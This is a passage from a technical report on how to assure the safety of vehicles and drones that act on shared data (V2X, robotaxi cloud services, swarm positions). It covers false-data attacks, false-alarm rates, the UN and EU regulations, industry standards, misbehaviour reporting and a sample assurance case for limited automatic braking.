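| Reliance on GPS alone | Swarm drones have no other way to check positions | Robotaxis also use lidar, cameras and maps; show drones depend heavily on GPS | Overstates for robotaxis, realistic for drone shows |
| Share of connected vehicles | 20% to 100% | About 1% of cars in the EU; every car in a robotaxi fleet | Overstates for V2X, realistic for robotaxis |
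| Human intervention | Nobody notices or responds | Drivers can ignore warnings; remote staff can help a few cars at a time | Overstates for one car, nearly realistic for a whole fleet |

Keeping a perception model secret should lower the estimated risk only slightly, because several attacks on shared perception also worked when researchers prepared them on a different model. Secrecy may protect robotaxis better than private cars, because the owner of a private car can take it apart and examine the software, while a robotaxi stays in the company's possession.

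Because only a small share of cars is connected, an attacker has fewer cars to mislead, but there are also fewer honest cars to contradict a false report.

### Independent sensors and shared services

Deployed fleets may be safer than the experiments suggest, mainly because their vehicles have their own sensors. A robotaxi does not need another vehicle's report to detect a car directly ahead, so a false report has less influence on its braking. The operator also knows every car in its fleet, which makes it hard for an outsider to add invented ones. If the operator discovers a false road closure, it can correct the map for all its cars at once.

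A robotaxi's sensors can detect whether the road ahead is clear, but not whether a street 3 kilometres away is closed or whether a real passenger placed an order. The car has to trust the cloud service for that information. Even a car with good sensors will stop if its software is designed to stop it when the link to the operator fails.

A false map or faulty update from a cloud service can also reach every car in a city, whereas a false V2X message sent directly from one vehicle affects only a stretch of road. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives a range of up to 800 metres for V2X messages from breakdown vehicles.

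Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one car stops per day, and the company can send someone to move it. If the failures all come from a shared cloud service, all 1,000 cars stop together about once every 1,000 days, and none stop on other days. The average number of stopped cars is the same, but the second case is far more dangerous for a city because 1,000 stopped cars can block ambulances and overwhelm the support staff.

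Experiments that put one false object in front of one car therefore exaggerate the danger from shared perception today. They also do not test the main weakness of centrally managed fleets, which is that many vehicles can fail at once. Only a few of the studies, such as the Manhattan model of disabled cars, examine failures on that scale. A real fleet's exposure depends on details companies rarely publish, such as whether they install new software on a few cars first and how long a car can drive safely without the cloud.

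### How soon the experiments could become realistic

New rules could make conditions for private cars more like those in the experiments. 范 reports that a draft Chinese standard would require V2X in new commercial buses and lorries starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. 范 also cites an industry source who says work has begun on a requirement for vehicles more generally. India plans to require V2X in all new motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028. TechInsights forecasts that about 25% of new cars in China will have V2X by 2030, depending on government action.

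Even then, the share among all cars would lag behind the share among new ones, because people keep their cars for many years. The larger change would come when cars start to brake automatically in response to shared data. In an ordinary car today, a false report affects the driving only if the driver believes it. Once the report goes directly to the driving software, it could cause unnecessary braking in every nearby car that accepts it, and cars of the same brand would probably respond in the same way.

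## What safety assurance has to demand

A car that brakes by itself in response to shared data needs stronger evidence of safety than one that only warns its driver. Its manufacturer has to show how much harm false data could do and why that harm is acceptable. Current laws and standards require some of this evidence but mostly let the manufacturer set the limits.

### Limits that engineers can test

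Nobody can test a requirement such as "the system shall resist false data", because it doesn't specify the attack or how much harm is acceptable. The requirements below specify both, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any law.

| Outcome | Illustrative requirement | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and congestion | With one dishonest car, total delay at a junction over an hour is at most 5% higher than without V2X | Shares of connected cars from 25% to 100% |
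| Unnecessary braking | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks cause braking harder than 4 m/s² | Closed-loop simulation and real vehicles |
| Collisions | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks cause a collision | Vehicles behind the victim, and an attacker trained to cause collisions |
| Incomplete missions | A swarm completes 95% of its missions when any one drone's position is wrong by up to 10 metres | The swarm size planned for real use |
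| Slower learning | Training takes at most 20% more trials when one adviser in ten is dishonest | The privacy noise of the real system |
| Slow recovery | Delay returns to within 5% of normal ten minutes after the false data stops | Attacks long enough for queues to build up |
| Blocked roads | At most one car per lane per kilometre stops in traffic | Loss of the cloud link across the whole fleet |

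The delay requirement uses a junction without V2X as its baseline because cooperation should not leave a city worse off than before. By the rough estimate given earlier, I-SIG with its default settings would fail this requirement, since an attacked junction had about 23% more delay than one without the system.

Braking and collisions need separate limits because a stronger attack can slow traffic while causing fewer collisions, as the merging experiment with learned policies showed.

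Proving that a collision rate is low also takes many tests. If 3,000 independent attacks cause no collision, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The closed-loop tests of shifted objects in CARLA had 22 runs, which could have ruled out only rates above about 13% even if none had ended in a collision. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. An attacker who knows how a detector works will choose a different attack, so testers should have the same knowledge and try to defeat the detector.

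### How false alarms add up

A manufacturer can meet almost any limit on successful attacks by setting its detector to flag more data, so safety assurance must also limit false alarms. A detector that checks shared data ten times a second and wrongly flags 5% of genuine frames raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 an hour.

One remedy is to react only after five alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that five consecutive honest frames all trigger alarms is 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3.2 million. With 36,000 checks an hour, that is about 0.01 false alarms an hour, or one every 89 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars would still raise about 11 an hour. If the fleet drove ten hours a day and suffered one real attack a month, its staff would see about 3,400 false alarms for each attack.

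The remedy also weakens detection. A detector that catches 70% of false frames flags all five frames of a half-second attack only 17% of the time (0.7^5). A longer attack gives it more chances, and on average it would need 1.65 seconds to collect five alarms in a row. At 100 km/h a car covers 46 metres in that time. A less strict rule catches more attacks but raises more false alarms:

| Alarms required in a five-frame window | Honest windows flagged per hour | Five-frame attacks caught |
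|---|---|---|
| At least one | 8,144 | 99.8% |
| At least three | 42 | 84% |
| All five | 0.01 | 17% |

These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic because most causes of error last longer than a tenth of a second. A lorry can block a lidar for several seconds, and tall buildings can distort GPS positions along a whole street. Suppose the detector still flags 5% of honest frames, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The false alarms then come in runs that average ten frames. There are 180 runs an hour, and 66% of them last at least five frames, so the five-in-a-row rule now lets through 118 false alarms an hour instead of 0.01.

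In the extreme case, the detector is either right or wrong for a whole encounter. Five checks then provide no more information than one, and the rule flags 5% of honest encounters and 70% of attacks.

Errors can also coincide across cars. A thousand cars with the same software may all raise false alarms in the same snowstorm, so a fleet that averages 11 an hour could produce hundreds within a few minutes. If the cars respond to an alarm by stopping, bad weather could block a city's roads much as an attack would. A manufacturer should therefore measure false alarms per hour in recorded traffic and report the worst hour as well as the average.

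### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker has to meet its cybersecurity requirements before an authority will approve a new model. UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. Under paragraph 7.3.3, the carmaker's risk assessment "shall further consider interactions with any external systems". An annex lists threats to consider and a remedy for each:

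| Threat in the annex | Listed remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forged V2X or satellite messages | "The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives" | False content from a sender with a valid certificate |
| Malicious V2X messages | The same | The same |
| Sybil attack | Secure storage of cryptographic keys | A car that misuses several of its own valid pseudonyms |
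| Falsified driving data, such as speed or mileage | Access control; comparing different sources is a suggestion | Whether to compare sources for V2X data |

False data is therefore within the regulation's scope, but the regulation's main remedy for false V2X messages is authentication, which cannot detect false data in a correctly signed message. Paragraph 7.3.4 partly closes this gap by requiring the carmaker to use another remedy if a listed one is "not sufficient for the risk identified". An approval authority could cite this clause to demand checks on message content, but the regulation does not specify how well such checks must work.

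Authentication was also hard to apply to satellite signals when the regulation was new. In 2023 a representative of the engineering association SAE International asked the UN's working party not to list such authentication as an example until carmakers had deployed it widely, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The regulation requires evidence from real use. Vehicles must support the analysis of "attempted or successful cyber-attacks", and carmakers must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their defences still work. Before approval, the authority or its technical service must also test a sample of the defences, alone or with the carmaker. But the regulation sets no limit on collisions or delay. It also applies only to road vehicles, so a city can install a roadside unit and a company can run a navigation app without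 needing approval under the regulation.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two instruments that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They have largely the same technical content but differ in legal force.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each member is expected to start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law. A member that cannot must tell the forum why.

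UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. This timing is consistent with the January 2027 start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

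Both instruments rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Japan's representative described them this way in a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is the same kind of document as an assurance case, so a manufacturer could include the limits proposed above. An authority could also ask for them, but it would have no official numbers to enforce.

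This first version of the rules largely leaves out shared data. The working group that drafted them listed "connectivity considerations" among the topics that the original texts do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*. The rules still require a car to respond safely to its surroundings, so a collision caused by a false V2X report would not be exempt. But they give little guidance on what evidence about other vehicles' data is sufficient.

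The rules for remote support have a similar gap. The draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A robotaxi company's safety case may therefore depend on remote assistance that has no common definition.

False traffic data is even further from the core of the rules, which cover the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of operating the vehicle. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, points out that this task excludes choosing a destination and planning a route. A car could therefore perform the whole regulated task correctly while following a route chosen by an attacker and adding to a citywide jam.

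### A safe stop that leaves the road open

The UN rules call the safe stopped state a "mitigated risk condition" instead of a minimal risk condition. They specify when a car must reach it, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would accept, for example, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, driving to the nearest parking space, or stopping in the lane, as the robotaxis did in Wuhan.

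A separate clause covers "unreasonable disruption to traffic", but neither the clause nor the proposed guidance on it, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), specifies how many stopped cars or minutes of delay would be unreasonable. Such disruption may also go unreported. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the text did not require a report when a car reached its safe state in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

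The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles are more specific. A car must stop "in the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road, and should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Passengers must be able to call the remote operator, if the safety concept includes one, and to get out once the car has stopped.

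"Safest possible" can still mean two different things. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an attainable condition, the best state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, from an expected one, which ignores those limits. Suppose a car on an elevated ring road has working brakes, steering and sensors and there is an exit ahead, but its software can only stop in its lane. Stopping there is the best attainable result, while the expected result is to take the exit. A requirement should use the expected condition, because otherwise a manufacturer could meet it more easily by building a less capable system.

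Existing test procedures don't cover this. The ISO (2024) standard on minimal risk manoeuvres gives test procedures for only the two simplest kinds, a straight stop and a stop in the lane, and both can block traffic.

The limit also has to apply to the fleet. Under the formula of Vivek and colleagues, a two-lane road 1 km long has a 2.8% chance of being completely blocked if one car stops in each lane, and a 10.7% chance if two do. To keep this risk below 5%, a city could accept only one stopped car per lane per kilometre. A company could test whether its fleet meets this limit by simulating the loss of the cloud link at rush hour and counting the cars that stop in traffic.

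China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by halting new robotaxi authorisations for several months, then allowed robotaxis on the roads again, as San Vicente reported. By early September Baidu had resumed part of its Wuhan service but had not explained what it had changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the cars would now stop somewhere safer. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is speeding up work on mandatory national standards, which will add more detailed technical requirements to the UN rules. The standards will cover cars that may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their operating area (Level 4).

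### Four standards and the gap between them

Manufacturers also follow industry standards for finding and reducing risks. Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers attacks, engineers list the threats to a vehicle's electronics, rate how feasible each attack is and how much damage it could do, and decide how to treat the risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

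Shared data does not fit this division well. When a neighbouring car sends a wrong position, the receiver usually can't tell whether the cause is a hacker, GPS spoofing or a badly mounted antenna. One engineering team might leave the case to the security analysis, while another assumes the security team's signature checks have dealt with it. A manufacturer should therefore analyse the effect of a false report once, whatever its cause, and use the result in both processes.

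Small harms to many people are also easy to overlook. ISO/SAE 21434 rates damage to road users, and a minute's delay for one driver would probably count as negligible, but a false traffic report can delay thousands of drivers by a minute each.

The other two standards bring the evidence together. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, including their cybersecurity. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case and lists many hazards that the case should address. UL 4600 is the closest match to the assurance case described below, but it leaves the manufacturer to choose and defend the numerical limits.

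### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Regulation 155 does not apply to drones. In the EU, an operator that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The common method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. It then rates the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are and how strong the evidence must be.

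SORA requires operators to plan for the failure of external services such as satellite navigation. This requirement covers jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still appears to work. SORA also assesses danger to people and aircraft, not whether the mission succeeds. A swarm that landed safely after mapping only half of a wildfire could meet every SORA requirement and still fail its mission, so an emergency service would need to specify in its contract what the mission must achieve.

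In the United States, the general rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace many case-by-case approvals for longer flights with standard permits and certificates. The FAA also proposed certifying the companies that supply drones with traffic data. This would put the supplier of shared flight plans under direct oversight, which Regulation 155 does not do for suppliers of road traffic data. Certification would not prove that a particular drone had reported its true position.

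Both systems have the same weakness for swarms. An operator could show that each drone is safe when its neighbours share accurate data, but in simulations by Yao and colleagues, one drone's false position could make a different drone crash. An approval should therefore cover the swarm as a unit, at the largest size the operator plans to fly.

### Reporting a dishonest car

Even a good detector in one car leaves the attacker free to mislead the next. V2X systems are meant to solve this by excluding dishonest senders in four steps:

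1. A car receives a signed message that conflicts with physics, with other messages or with its own sensors.
2. It sends a report with the evidence to a central Misbehaviour Authority.
3. The authority compares reports from many cars and decides whether the sender is at fault.
4. The certificate system then withdraws the sender's right to take part.

For the second step, the European standard TS 103 759, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023), specifies how cars and roadside units report their local detections to the authority. Yoshizawa and Preneel (2022) criticised the European approach to reporting in *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken*. ETSI has since revised the specification, most recently in January 2026, so the criticism may no longer apply in full.

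Pseudonyms make the last two steps difficult. According to ISO/TC 204, the ISO committee for intelligent transport, EU policy requires them for routine messages. Ten reports about ten pseudonyms could therefore concern ten cars or one. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) lists a Linkage Authority alongside the Misbehaviour Authority. In the American design, linkage data lets receivers recognise all of an excluded car's certificates without revealing its earlier movements.

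Europe excludes a dishonest car mainly by refusing to issue it new certificates and waiting for the ones it holds to expire. EU policy has allowed cars to store up to three months' supply, so a dishonest car could keep sending valid messages for weeks after the authority had identified it. Exclusion can limit a long campaign of false messages, but it is too slow to stop an attack that takes seconds.

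The Misbehaviour Authority could also receive too many reports. If each of Europe's 2.5 million V2X cars drove for an hour a day and raised 0.01 false alarms an hour, it would receive about 25,000 mistaken reports a day. Some honest cars with a faulty sensor would be reported many times. Attackers could also file false reports, or use objects like those in the TrustFlip tests to make honest cars report one another. The authority therefore needs its own limit on wrongful exclusions and a quick way to reverse them.

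Certificates are in daily use on European roads, but there is much less evidence for the rest of the chain. The European Commission's contact point, which publishes the list of trusted certificate authorities, has a notice on its website that it is "currently being piloted". In the United States, the highway agency was still helping manufacturers test their misbehaviour reports in June 2026. A manufacturer therefore can't yet assume in an assurance case that someone will promptly exclude a dishonest sender, though neither fact proves that reporting doesn't work.

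### A short assurance case

A car might, for example, receive a V2X report of a stopped vehicle beyond a bend. Until its own sensors confirm the report, its software would be allowed to brake at no more than 2 m/s² for two seconds, and only once per kilometre.

At 100 km/h, this lowers the speed to about 86 km/h. If the report is true, the car can then make an emergency stop in 40 metres instead of 55, assuming full braking at 7 m/s². If the report is false, a driver behind who does not react will be 4 metres closer after the two seconds.

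The main claim is that on motorways, at up to 100 km/h, the function does not raise the risk of a collision even if a nearby sender is dishonest. It rests on these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Only holders of a valid certificate can trigger the function | Tests of signature checks and key storage | Available through existing approval |
| No message, true or false, can cause more than the permitted braking | Software review and track tests | Manufacturer can produce it now |
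| The car is safe if it ignores every report | Ordinary safety tests with V2X switched off | Manufacturer can produce it now |
| Drivers behind can cope with the gentle braking | Tests with human drivers at realistic distances | **Missing** |
| Honest mistakes rarely trigger the braking | False alarms per hour in recorded traffic, including the worst hour | **Missing** |
| A dishonest sender loses access within a stated time | Records from a working revocation system | **Missing** |
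| One faulty update cannot make the whole fleet brake | Records of updates tried on a few cars first | **Missing from public records** |

The strongest part of this argument is that the software limits braking whatever a message contains. An attacker who evades every detector, or poses as 50 vehicles, can therefore cause at most one gentle slowdown per kilometre for each car in range. The limit also makes the missing revocation records less serious, because a dishonest sender that stays active for weeks can only repeat a small harm.

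This reduces the benefit, because a car that braked fully on the report could stop well before the bend. To justify full braking, the manufacturer would have to show that its detector rejects false reports from attackers who know how it works. Most published detection rates do not come from such a test.

The case is also valid only for its stated use. In a platoon with gaps of 5 metres, a follower that failed to react to the same gentle braking would be 1 metre from the car ahead after two seconds. A manufacturer would need a new case to use the function there. If it could not find out how human drivers behind would react, it could replace the automatic braking with a warning to the driver.
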